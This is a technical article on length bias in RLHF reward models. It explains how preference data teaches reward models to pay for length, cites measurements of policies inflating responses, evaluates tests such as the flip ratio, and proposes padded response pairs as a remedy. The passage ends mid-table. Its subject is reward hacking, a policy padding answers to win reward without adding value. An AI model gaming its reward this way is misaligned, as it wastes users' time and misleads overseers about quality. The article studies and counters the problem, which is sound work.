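# Padded Response Pairs as a Remedy for Length Bias in Reward Models

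## Why reward models learn to pay for length

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It comes late in the making of a chatbot, after the model has learned from a large body of text and then, in supervised fine-tuning, from example answers to instructions. RLHF moves the model towards the kind of answer that people pick when they see two side by side. Since the method was first used on language models, it has also made answers longer during training, and the extra words often add nothing. Much of the cause is the reward model, the component that scores the answers. One remedy is for developers to add pairs to the reward model's training data in which one answer is only a padded version of the other.

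### From preference pairs to a policy

Developers train a reward model on thousands of preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. The labels can come from paid annotators, votes on a question-and-answer site, or another AI model. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer on top that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. Developers then train the policy, which is the language model they want to improve, to produce responses that get higher numbers.

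The link between pairs and numbers is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, and which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still gives as the usual formulation. Write R(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(R(x, y₁)) / [exp(R(x, y₁)) + exp(R(x, y₂))]

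Only the gap between the two scores matters here. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of one unit gives the higher-scoring response about 73%, and a gap of two gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt would not change the probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt.

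Developers can use the scores in several ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses and shifts the policy towards those with high scores, with a KL penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and adjusts the policy according to how far each score is above or below the group's average. Best-of-N selection draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without further training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

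If extra words raise the score, PPO, GRPO and best-of-N will all select for them. DPO has no explicit score, but the same thing happens with its implicit one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Park and colleagues in which DPO's implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data, but substantially on responses sampled from the trained policy.

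### How length becomes a cue

People do pick the longer answer more often, though not by much. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the preferred response was the longer one. The rate was 55.7% on WebGPT (long-form questions with human labels), 59.6% on Stack (technical questions with labels from upvotes) and 63.1% on RLCD (conversations with machine-made labels). *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) finds that preferred responses are generally longer across 14 common preference datasets. The difference can be very slight, as in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), where preferred responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

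Raters have a good reason to prefer longer answers, since a fuller answer often helps more and takes more words to write. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adds that users sometimes explicitly ask for detail, and leaves open whether the true correlation between length and preference is zero. A less good reason is that complex answers are hard to judge. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that raters may take length as a sign of thoroughness even where a short answer would serve better.

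The label tells the two reasons apart no better than a ballot tells us why somebody voted. It marks the winner and nothing else.

Even a small skew toward longer responses in the labels is enough to make a reward model reward length. Suppose the model's only input for a WebGPT pair were which response was longer. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it would fit the labels best by scoring the longer one about 0.23 higher, the gap that corresponds to 55.7%. For RLCD the gap would be about 0.54. A real reward model also receives the content, and if content explained every label, the reward for length could fall to zero. But content and length are correlated.

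As a toy example, suppose that every 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a dataset's responses make exactly one useful point. Reward model A gives one unit for each useful point, and reward model B gives one unit for every 40 tokens, regardless of content. A and B produce the same score gap for any pair in this dataset, so they predict the same label with the same probability, and even a million more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. But if a policy is trained against each model, adding 40 tokens of restatement to an answer raises its score by one unit under B and not at all under A. Restatement is also easier to produce than another useful point.

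Natural data is never this clean, because it includes some short answers that beat long rambling ones, and these pull a reward model towards A. But the toy case is an extreme version of a real problem. Lamparth and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that many reward functions fit the same preference data, however large the sample, so a feature that merely accompanies quality can look exactly like one that makes a response good. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, describe length as a confounder for the same reason. They add that the shortcut is easy to miss, because a reward model that has learned it can do almost perfectly on held-out test pairs that have the same skew as the training pairs.

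Singhal and colleagues offer some evidence of how a slight lean toward length in the data becomes a strong one in the model. They followed individual training pairs across several passes through the data and recorded how far the reward model scored the preferred response above the other. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, so the reward models had trouble learning much from them. The pairs with large margins were mostly ones in which the longer response was preferred. When a reward model scored the wrong response much higher, that response was overwhelmingly the longer one. Length was easy to learn, and the resulting scores depended on it far more than the labels did. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

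### What the policies did in 2023

Before 2023, researchers had noticed that RLHF makes answers longer, but had mostly attributed this to a quirk of PPO. Singhal and colleagues studied the effect in detail, using Llama-7B models (small and old by today's standards) on the three datasets above. PPO increased mean response length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Reward also rose, but on WebGPT almost all of the gain disappeared when they compared responses of similar length.

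In their most informative experiment, they replaced the reward model with a reward that depended only on length, 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|, and ran PPO again. This reward is highest when a response hits a target length L and decreases as the length moves away from L in either direction. They then had simulated annotators (a panel of OpenAI models under varied prompts) compare the resulting policy with the starting model. As a further check, they added a baseline with no training, which drew eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest.

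| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| PPO, learned reward | 230 tokens, 58% wins | 257 tokens, 58% wins | 94 tokens, 63% wins |
| PPO, length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% wins | 252 tokens, 59% wins | 98 tokens, 64% wins |
| Longest of eight samples | 141 tokens, 48% wins | 249 tokens, 57% wins | 117 tokens, 52% wins |

The length-only reward nearly matched the learned one on every dataset, and on two of them it was a point ahead. This reflects badly on the learned rewards, which were supposed to capture what people value in an answer but did little better than a target word count.

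Singhal and colleagues warn that simulated annotators may themselves favour long answers, in which case both policies won partly because of the judges' bias. The last row of the table suggests that this bias isn't the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest-of-eight responses were longer than those of the length-only policy but did little or no better than the starting model. So PPO with a length target changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible. Long, repetitive text would take the policy far from its starting point, so writing more descriptively may have been the way to reach the target with the least penalty. When they removed the penalty, the win rate dropped to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD but hardly moved on Stack. These results fit their explanation but don't prove it.

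The table also shows that, on WebGPT, the learned reward led to responses of 230 tokens, nearly twice the 118 of the length-only policy. The additional 112 tokens gained only two percentage points with the judges, so the learned reward made responses much longer than those questions needed.

### Whether the problem persists

Reward models have improved a lot since then, and their developers know about length bias, but responses still grow during training. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 models with standard GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model of 2025. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding chat prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model's average response grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and the 4-billion-parameter model's from 1,139 to 2,374. Both models' Arena-Hard scores also rose. But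 on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, the smaller model's responses grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

Lamparth and colleagues used the same reward model, also with GRPO, and saw little length inflation, with responses growing from 192 tokens before training to 204 after. Their policy was a smaller Llama model, the run lasted only 600 steps, and they cut off every response at 256 tokens during training, which left little room to grow. The amount of length inflation therefore depends on the policy, the duration of training and the token limit as well as on the reward model, and a short run with a low limit is weak evidence about a long run without one.

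Tests on reward models in isolation give more mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five, four of them at or near the state of the art. For a set of grade-school maths problems, a language model wrote a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer and a wordier version of the correct answer, averaging 171, 184 and 477 words respectively. A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. None of the five did. An older model built on DeBERTa, an earlier type of language model, showed the classic bias towards wordy answers. Several of the newer ones instead scored the wordy correct answer too low, sometimes below the incorrect one. Fein and colleagues link this to the newer models' curated training data, which is meant to remove the preference for long answers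 and seems to have overcorrected.

Length bias may depend on the kind of prompt, which could partly explain how a family of reward models can penalise wordy maths answers while a policy doubles its length in chat. When Lamparth and colleagues scored 64 responses to each prompt, the scores of the Skywork model from the GRPO runs had a correlation of 0.13 with length on AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, but only 0.02 on maths problems. A correlation of 0.13 is small, and some of it may reflect real differences in quality. But a policy trained for a long time on a small, steady reward for length can still learn to write much longer responses. This explanation is a guess; neither group tested it directly.

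Some of the growth in length also comes from the training algorithm. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on AI-written code, cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that GRPO has its own optimisation bias, which lengthens outputs, especially incorrect ones. They found it in training where a program checks the answer and no learned reward model is used, so repairing the reward model would not remove this part of the growth.

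### The idea of the remedy

In the toy dataset, reward models A and B agreed on every pair because no pair varied length without also varying content. The remedy is to add pairs in which only length varies. Each pair consists of an existing response and a version padded with filler, repetition or unneeded caveats that makes the same points. The label is either a tie or a preference for the shorter version, so the extra length gets no credit. A scores the two versions the same, while B scores the padded one higher and incurs a training loss for it. With enough such pairs, training should push a reward model away from B. The ordinary preference pairs stay in the training data, so an answer that is longer because it has more content can still score higher. In theory this removes the length bias, but it depends on the padding leaving the content unchanged.

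## How to measure whether a reward model pays for length

Before adding padded pairs, a developer needs to know whether the reward model rewards length, and on what kind of prompt. The tests below cover the preference data, then scores for ordinary responses, then scores for responses deliberately lengthened or shortened. A reward model can pass all of them and still cause problems later. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed dataset cannot show whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another feature.

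### Always picking the longer response

The simplest check, which needs no reward model, is to count how often the longer response won. This gives the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer response. The standard reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained had accuracies of 61.5% on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD, compared with 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% for the rule. The WebGPT reward model had 7 billion parameters and beat the rule by 5.8 percentage points.

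A small margin like that is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the reward model relies on length, because the model and the rule may be right about different pairs. A rate of 50% doesn't show that the model ignores length either. Singhal and colleagues balanced the RLCD data so that winners were longer as often as they were shorter, by the same margins, and trained a new reward model on it. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length, down from 0.67. The rule measures a skew in the data, so a developer has to look at the reward model's own scores to find out what it learned.

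### Correlation between score and length

The usual next step is to sample some responses, score them and compute the correlation between score and length. It runs from −1 (the score always falls as length grows) through 0 to +1. There are two ways to do this, and they can give opposite answers. A pooled correlation puts the responses to all prompts together. A within-prompt correlation takes the responses to one prompt at a time and then averages over the prompts:

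within-prompt correlation = average over prompts x of corr(R(x, y), length of y)

Take two prompts with three responses each. The numbers here are invented.

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "What year did the war end?" | 20, 40, 60 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 |
| "Explain how vaccines work" | 220, 240, 260 | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 |

Within each prompt, the correlation between length and score is −1, because every extra 20 tokens lowers the score by 0.2. Pooled across all six responses, the correlation is +0.95, because the second prompt has both longer responses and higher scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, subtracting 2 from every score on the second prompt changes none of the reward model's predictions about which response people would prefer, but it lowers the pooled correlation from +0.95 to −0.16.

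GRPO and best-of-N selection both compare responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt figure is the one to trust. A policy trained on the toy scores above would learn to write shorter answers, regardless of the pooled correlation.

Pooled and within-prompt correlations between reward and length differ widely in practice. Fein and colleagues scored 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts with five reward models. Ignoring signs, the pooled correlation averaged 0.316 and the within-prompt correlation 0.10. A published length correction reduced the pooled figure to 0.037, but the within-prompt figure rose slightly, to 0.116.

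Even the within-prompt correlation has weaknesses. It doesn't hold quality fixed, so a reward model that rightly scores fuller answers higher will show a positive correlation. It also doesn't measure how steeply score rises with length. If scores rose by exactly 0.01 for every 100 tokens, the correlation would be 1, but the KL penalty would probably outweigh so small an incentive. It therefore makes sense to compute the slope as well, in points of reward per 100 tokens. Finally, the correlation can be near zero if the score rises with length up to a point and then falls.

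### Reward gain at equal length

If a developer has already trained a policy and seen its responses grow, the next thing to find out is how much of the rise in reward came from the growth. Singhal and colleagues sorted responses from the starting model and from the trained policy into buckets 20 tokens wide, and compared average scores inside each bucket. Write ΔR for the overall rise in average reward, n_b for the number of responses in bucket b from both models together, and N for the total. Then

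non-length reward gain = Σ_b (n_b / N) × (average score after training in b − average score before training in b)

non-length share = non-length reward gain / ΔR

Suppose the starting model writes eight short responses with an average reward of 0 and two long ones with an average reward of 1. The trained policy writes two short responses that average 0.1 and eight long ones that average 1.1. Average reward rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. Within each length bucket it rises by only 0.1, so the non-length share of the gain is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. The rest comes from the trained policy writing more long responses.

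For standard PPO, the non-length share was 2.0% on WebGPT, 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD. The higher share on Stack may not mean less length bias. Singhal and colleagues point out that the starting model's responses there were already close to the token limit, so PPO had little room to gain reward by writing more.

The two models can be compared within a bucket only if both have responses in it, and on WebGPT and Stack their response lengths hardly overlapped. They therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the policy closer to its starting point. The shares of the gain not explained by length were then 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. The WebGPT share changed a lot, but length still accounted for about 85% of the gain there.

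The non-length share is not a reliable measure of real improvement. Some of the reward for moving into longer buckets may be for useful content that needed more words, and some of the gain within a bucket may come from another bias, such as one toward a confident tone.

### Length-controlled accuracy

None of the tests so far uses a case where people clearly preferred the short answer. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, look for exactly those cases. They divided responses into five length bins, with boundaries set by how long the responses in their training data were:

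| Bin | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Very short | up to 41 |
| Short | 41 to 98 |
| Medium | 98 to 204 |
| Long | 204 to 377 |
| Very long | 377 to 5,220 |

Length-controlled accuracy uses pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. It includes only pairs in which the winner was at least two length bins shorter than the loser, such as a short winner against a long loser. The accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the reward model also scores the winner higher. It differs from length-controlled win rate, which rates a policy's responses.

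These labels are probably better evidence about content than most, since voters tend to prefer longer answers and here they chose the shorter ones. A reward model that scored at random would get 50%. Kim and colleagues' baseline, an ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters, got 24.9%, which means it scored the long loser above the short winner in about three pairs out of four.

A reward model that always scored the shorter response higher would get 100% on pairs where the shorter response won, but it would be useless. A developer should therefore also compute the accuracy on pairs where the winner was at least two bins longer. An accuracy near 50% on both sets would suggest a reward model that no longer rewards length but can't judge content either.

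### The flip ratio

In Chatbot Arena pairs, as in any natural pairs, the two responses differ in content as well as length. Kim and colleagues deal with this by editing. For a pair (A, B) they had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write several versions of each response with the same content, at the length of the other response. A reward model then scored each edited version against the unedited response on the other side. If the ranking reversed, that counted as a flip:

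F(A, B) = number of flipped comparisons / number of comparisons

A pair with F above 0.5 counts as length-biased.

In this example, again with invented scores, response A has 300 tokens and scores 2.1, and response B has 80 tokens and scores 1.6. The reward model therefore ranks A above B.

| Edit | Scores of the five versions | Flips if | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cut to about 80 tokens | 1.9, 1.5, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2 | below B's 1.6 | 4 |
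| B stretched to about 300 tokens | 2.4, 2.3, 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 | above A's 2.1 | 3 |

Seven of the ten comparisons flipped, so F = 0.7 and the pair counts as biased. The reward model ranked A first mostly because A was longer. If A's shortened versions had all stayed above 1.6 and B's lengthened versions had all stayed below 2.1, F would be 0 and the ranking would not depend on length.

Kim and colleagues computed the ratio for 49,861 pairs and flagged 23,651 of them, or 47.4%. Most ratios were close to 0 or 1, and few were around 0.5, so a slightly different threshold would probably have flagged a similar number.

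The 47.4% comes from pairs in which length bias was most likely, so it is not the rate in ordinary preference data. Kim and colleagues started with 699,000 pairs and kept only those in which the preferred response was longer and the two responses fell into different length bins. They also dropped the pairs with the most extreme differences, which left about 225,000, and sampled 50,000 of these for editing.

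The paper also leaves unclear which model produced the scores. Kim and colleagues discarded the dataset's labels and rescored every pair with a "reference reward model", which they name as OpenLLaMA-3B. But elsewhere in the paper, OpenLLaMA-3B is the base language model, with no preference training, and the reward model built on it is called HH-RLHF_RM_OpenLLaMA-3B. A base language model has no scoring layer. If they simply attached one, its weights would ordinarily start out random, and the 47.4% flip rate would describe arbitrary scores. More likely they meant the trained reward model, which got 24.9% on length-controlled accuracy, so a high flip rate would not be surprising. Because the paper doesn't say which model it was, the 47.4% figure is provisional.

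One limit of the flip ratio, whichever model does the scoring, is that it counts reversals in both directions. If the reward model first scored the shorter response higher and padding that response reversed the ranking, the pair still counts as a flip, even though it suggests that the model penalises length. A developer can avoid this by counting only pairs in which the reward model first scored the longer response higher, which is also how Kim and colleagues explain a flip.

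Whether an edit flips the preference also depends on the original gap between the scores. When A and B have almost equal scores, a trivial edit will flip the preference. When A leads by three points, a reward model that adds half a point for padding won't flip it, even though a policy could still gain that half point by padding. The average change in score per edit would reveal such cases. Finally, if shortening A removed something useful, the flip was correct, so the ratio is reliable only if the edits preserve useful content.

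### Rewriting correct answers at length

Correctness is easier to check on maths problems. For the maths test described earlier, Fein and colleagues had a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each problem in the GSM8K dataset 100 times. They took one correct and one incorrect attempt, and had the same model rewrite the correct one to be at least two to three times longer with the same final answer.

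The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, and the correlations Fein and colleagues measured between the same models' scores and response length. The within-prompt correlations come from 64 sampled responses per prompt. The pooled correlations are rank correlations from RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, so their exact size isn't comparable with the within-prompt ones.

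| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer | Within-prompt, GSM8K | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Pooled, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.297 | +0.168 | +0.611 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.022 | +0.134 | +0.267 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −0.005 | +0.065 | +0.296 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −0.024 | +0.088 | +0.465 |
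| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | +0.030 | −0.061 | +0.369 |

DeBERTa does no better than chance with concise answers, but its accuracy is 34 points higher with wordy ones. Its accuracy rose because the correct answer became the longer one, not because it got better at maths. Anyone who looked only at the results for wordy answers would have picked DeBERTa as the best of the five reward models.

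The other four models did worse when the correct answer was wordy, by 7.5 points (Skywork-Llama-8B) to 25 points (AllenAI-Llama-8B). This does not necessarily mean they are biased against length.

The correlations don't support the idea that these reward models penalize length itself. If they did, scores should fall with length among ordinary answers to GSM8K problems, but all four correlations there are within 0.03 of zero. On AlpacaEval's chat prompts, three of the four models slightly favor longer responses, and AllenAI-Llama-8B slightly favors shorter ones. The pooled correlations are all clearly positive, but as the toy example showed, they are weak evidence of what a policy would learn.

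So the four newer models penalize one kind of long response, a correct maths answer that a language model has rewritten to be wordy, rather than length in general. The rewrites were nearly three times as long as the concise answers, so the models may penalize only great length, which ordinary samples may rarely reach. The rewriting prompt also asked for more explanation and additional context, so the models may have reacted to digressions. Or the rewriting may have introduced mistakes. Fein and colleagues checked the original answers for correctness but describe no such check on the rewrites. They did recover much of the lost accuracy by removing a length direction from the reward models' internal activations, but they built that direction from wordy rewrites too, so it may capture more than length.

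A reward model makes an error when it ranks a wrong answer above a correct one because the correct one is wordy. AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked the wrong answer higher in about 44% of problems when the correct answer was wordy, up from 19% when it was concise. Scoring a padded answer below its concise original is not an error, because a padded pair with a preference for the shorter version would train the model to do that.

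Checking the final answers and steps of the rewrites would help to find the cause of a drop in score, as would rewriting the incorrect answers in the same way. If a reward model lowers the scores of padded right and wrong answers by the same amount, it is reacting to the wordiness. If it lowers the scores of the right answers much more, the rewriting has probably damaged the solutions.

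## How to lengthen a response without changing its content

The flip ratio, the maths test and padded pairs all rely on an edit that changes only the length of a response. Mistakes in the edit do more harm in padded pairs because the reward model trains on those pairs. If a lengthened response contains a useful fact that the original lacks, the pair teaches the reward model to give no credit for useful facts.

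Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call a response verbose if its meaning could be expressed in fewer tokens. A good lengthening edit therefore adds only text that could be removed without changing the meaning.

### Six kinds of edit

The table shows six edits to one invented answer about how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Each word, numeral and punctuation mark counts as one token, which is close to how a real tokenizer handles plain English.

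| Edit | Response | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | Boil the egg for six minutes, then put it in cold water to stop it cooking. | 18 |
| Filler sentences | Great question! There are a few things to keep in mind here. Boil the egg for six minutes, then put it in cold water to stop it cooking. I hope this helps! | 37 |
| Redundant phrases | Boil the egg for a total time of six minutes, then after that put it in water that is cold in order to stop it from cooking any further. | 31 |
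| Repeated sentence | Boil the egg for six minutes, then put it in cold water to stop it cooking. So the egg needs six minutes of boiling, followed by cold water. | 32 |
| Extra caveat | Boil the egg for six minutes, then put it in cold water to stop it cooking. Please note that results may vary depending on your situation. | 29 |
| Looser paraphrase | The way to do this is to let the egg boil for six minutes. Once that time is up, you should move it into cold water, which will stop it cooking. | 35 |
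| Format change | Steps: 1. Boil the egg for six minutes. 2. Put the egg in cold water. Reason for step 2: the cold water stops the egg cooking. | 33 |

Kim and colleagues used all of these except the caveat, and also mixed several in one response. Caveats belong on the list because chatbots often add them. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) lists generic caveats, restated questions and stock openings as typical forms of needless text.

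Adding filler sentences is the safest edit because it leaves the original wording unchanged. However, the "Great question!" in the table flatters the user, so the two versions differ in flattery as well as length, and the reward model could learn from either difference. Duller filler would avoid the difference in flattery.

Inserting redundant phrases into existing sentences keeps a reward model from detecting the padding by a stock opening or closing line. But each insertion alters a meaningful clause and can change its meaning. For example, changing "six minutes" to "a minimum of six minutes" adds three words and changes the instruction.

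A sentence added as repetition should restate a point already in the response. A language model may instead add a conclusion drawn from that point. An added caveat is padding only if it would fit almost any answer, as "results may vary" does.

Looser paraphrase gives the editor the least control, since every word may change. Padded pairs that add headings and numbering could teach a reward model to ignore useful layout along with length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one response had a list-like structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Some of that preference is probably justified, because a numbered list makes steps easier to follow, so it makes sense to keep format changes to a small share of the edits.

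### Inserting text or rewriting the response

A program can pad a response without a language model by inserting stock sentences from a list around the original ones or by repeating an original sentence. This keeps every original word and adds no new false claims if the stock sentences are harmless. But the padding is repetitive: with 50 stock sentences and 20,000 padded responses, each stock sentence appears at least 400 times on average. A reward model can learn to penalize those 50 sentences without learning anything about length.

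Rewriting by a language model gives far more variety. Bharadwaj and colleagues instructed GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, to make a response longer and change nothing else, but their own example adds new content. In the short version, exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging and cycling, at least 30 minutes a day, resistance training and the hormone cortisol.

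Even narrower instructions can fail to preserve content. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026), three language models were given 86 student essays and an expert's comments. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models shifted the essays' meaning further than the students' own revisions did. Part of the shift may come from the expert's comments, or from style changes that the measure also picks up.

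In one grammar edit, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, clearly changed the student's meaning. The student had written that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America is not ready for them. Haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America is not ready and dropped the "perhaps".

Language models also correct errors when they rewrite text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. In one of their examples, a reward model gave a film review full of typos a score of −7.6. They had GPT-4o rewrite the review so that it no longer began with a vowel, and the score rose to −5.6 because the rewrite had also fixed the spelling. If the original response in a padded pair has typos, the padded version has none and the original is labelled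 as better, the pair teaches the reward model to prefer typos.

Reber and colleagues' remedy is to rewrite twice. A developer has the model lengthen the response, then shorten the lengthened version, and pairs the two rewrites. The original is left out, so both versions in the pair have clean spelling and the same tone. To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the opening letter affected the score. The true effect should be about zero. With one rewrite, the estimate moved further from zero as the typos became more frequent, but with two it stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost roughly $60.

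The method assumes that the unwanted changes are the same in both directions. That is reasonable for spelling but less so for length, because lengthening tends to add claims and shortening tends to drop them. If the longer rewrite adds the cortisol claim and the shorter one drops it, the two versions still differ in content. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) acknowledges that an edit aimed at one attribute can accidentally change others, and adds pairs labeled as ties to counter this.

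A compromise is to have a language model write only the added sentences and a program insert them. The filler then varies, both versions keep the same typos, and any new claim must be in the added sentences, which are short enough to check. This would be a sensible default for most padded pairs.

### Lengthening short responses or shortening long ones

A developer can also make a padded pair by shortening a long response. Kim and colleagues edited in both directions and kept pairs up to three length bins apart. A 300-token response could therefore have to shrink to 41 tokens or fewer, about 14% of its length, and such cuts probably did not always preserve the meaning.

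The kind of error introduced depends on which model does the editing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) studies documents that language models edited many times. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% of the damage by two newer models, Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, which mostly distorted or invented content. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, so its shortened versions are likely to have missing points. A single edit should do less damage than many, but checking only for missing points would overlook most of the newer models' errors.

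A big advantage of shortening is that the longer response in each pair contains the policy's own padding, not an imitation of it. For example, if a policy writes 400 tokens, of which 150 restate the question and repeat earlier points, an editor can delete only those 150 and pair the shortened version with the original.

Reber and colleagues also point out that adding an attribute to responses that lack it can change the score by a very different amount than removing it from responses that have it. A reward model trained only on lengthened short answers may therefore still score naturally long ones too highly, which is a good reason to train on shortened long answers as well.

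### How much text to add

To measure the flip ratio, Kim and colleagues matched the length of each edited response to the length bin of the other response in the pair. When a response is instead paired with its own padded version, the other response is only a convenient source of realistic target lengths.

Bins are a crude way to measure changes in length. Going from 97 to 99 tokens counts as a change, but going from 205 to 376 does not. Kim and colleagues defend the very wide top bin because only about 5.6% of their responses had more than 512 tokens, which is fair for their data. But the larger Qwen3 policy described earlier doubled its average length on Arena-Hard without leaving that bin. An edit that doubled a response's length within that bin would not count as a change of length.

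A ratio avoids this, and the growth in response length under real policies suggests which ratios to use. Responses from the older PPO policies grew by a factor of 2.3 on WebGPT and about 1.3 on Stack, and those from the Qwen3 policy grew by a factor of 2.0. Drawing a ratio at random between roughly 1.2 and 2.5 for each pair would cover this range. If every padded response were three times as long as its original, the reward model could learn to penalize only extreme length and keep rewarding the first few hundred extra tokens.

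Length ratios don't work well for very short answers. "Paris" is one token, so putting it in a polite sentence can multiply its length by 20. Borisov and colleagues measure excess length in characters beyond a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest response that is still correct, clear and sufficient. For questions with one-word answers, a developer can likewise add a fixed number of tokens instead of multiplying the length.

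Counting tokens after each edit is worthwhile, whatever the target, because a model told to expand a text may shorten parts of it. Abdulhai and colleagues print an example in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to expand an essay, cut one passage from 70 words to 56, though the rest of the essay may have grown.

### Padding that resembles the policy's own

In policy training, the reward model scores the policy's writing, not an editor's. If its training pairs were padded only with phrases like "in order to" and "after that", it may still reward headings and restated questions.

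Policies add different kinds of material depending on the prompt. Borisov and colleagues tested 76 chatbots on 304 prompts that needed only a short answer. The typical fault was adding unrequested content when the prompt was vague or meaningless, and surrounding the code with explanation and formatting when the prompt called for one line of code.

The right mix of padding also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues sorted by hand wordy answers that were not fully correct into five types: repeating the question, listing several answers, being vague, adding detail and adding formatting. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, 67.86% of these answers on a general knowledge test repeated the question, while on questions about research papers the most common type was listing several answers (47.62%). Those percentages come from a 2024 model told to be brief, so they are not suitable targets for padding. A developer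 can instead take a few hundred long responses from the current policy, tally the needless text by type, and pad in about the same proportions.

A response can't be padded with extra guesses, because they add wrong answers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when asked what costumes the teenagers in a story had to wear. The correct answer was bunny costumes.

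### Checking that the content survived

Kim and colleagues could verify length by counting, but to check content they trained a classifier on about 945,000 pairs. About half were length edits, and they labelled all of these as having the same meaning. The rest came from prompts that told GPT-4o-mini to change the content and keep the length, and they labelled all of these as having different meanings. They then ran the classifier on the same pairs and kept each length edit that it rated at least 50% likely to preserve the meaning. About 472,000 of 474,000 (99.6%) passed.

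That isn't reassuring, because the labels didn't come from people who had read the pairs. Each label records only which kind of prompt produced the edit, so a classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would keep every length edit, including any in which GPT-4o-mini added or dropped a claim. The actual classifier had also trained on about 95% of the pairs it was filtering.

The classifier used as a filter may have relied on length instead of meaning. If it compared each edit with its original, as its purpose implies, then the two responses differed in length in the "same meaning" group and had about the same length in the other, so it could have got nearly every label right from length alone. Kim and colleagues describe no test that would rule this out.

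Some of the labels are also doubtful. The paper's example of a content change is a sentence about a new smartphone, and the edited version drops little more than the fact that the release came after delays. Pairs like that are labeled as different in meaning, while a length edit that adds a claim is labeled as keeping the same meaning. The classifier's input was also limited to 512 tokens for the prompt and both responses combined, so two 300-token responses would not fit.

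A developer can test such a filter on paraphrases of the same length as the original and on lengthened responses with a false claim added. A filter that relies on length would reject the harmless paraphrases and accept the responses with false claims.

A stronger check is to list claims. A language model other than the editor lists every claim in each response, without seeing the other response, and the developer then matches the two lists in both directions. For Bharadwaj and colleagues' exercise example, the comparison comes out like this:

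| Short version | Long version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise improves cardiovascular health | People may see better cardiovascular function | Weaker |
| It strengthens muscles | Resistance training strengthens muscles | Narrower |
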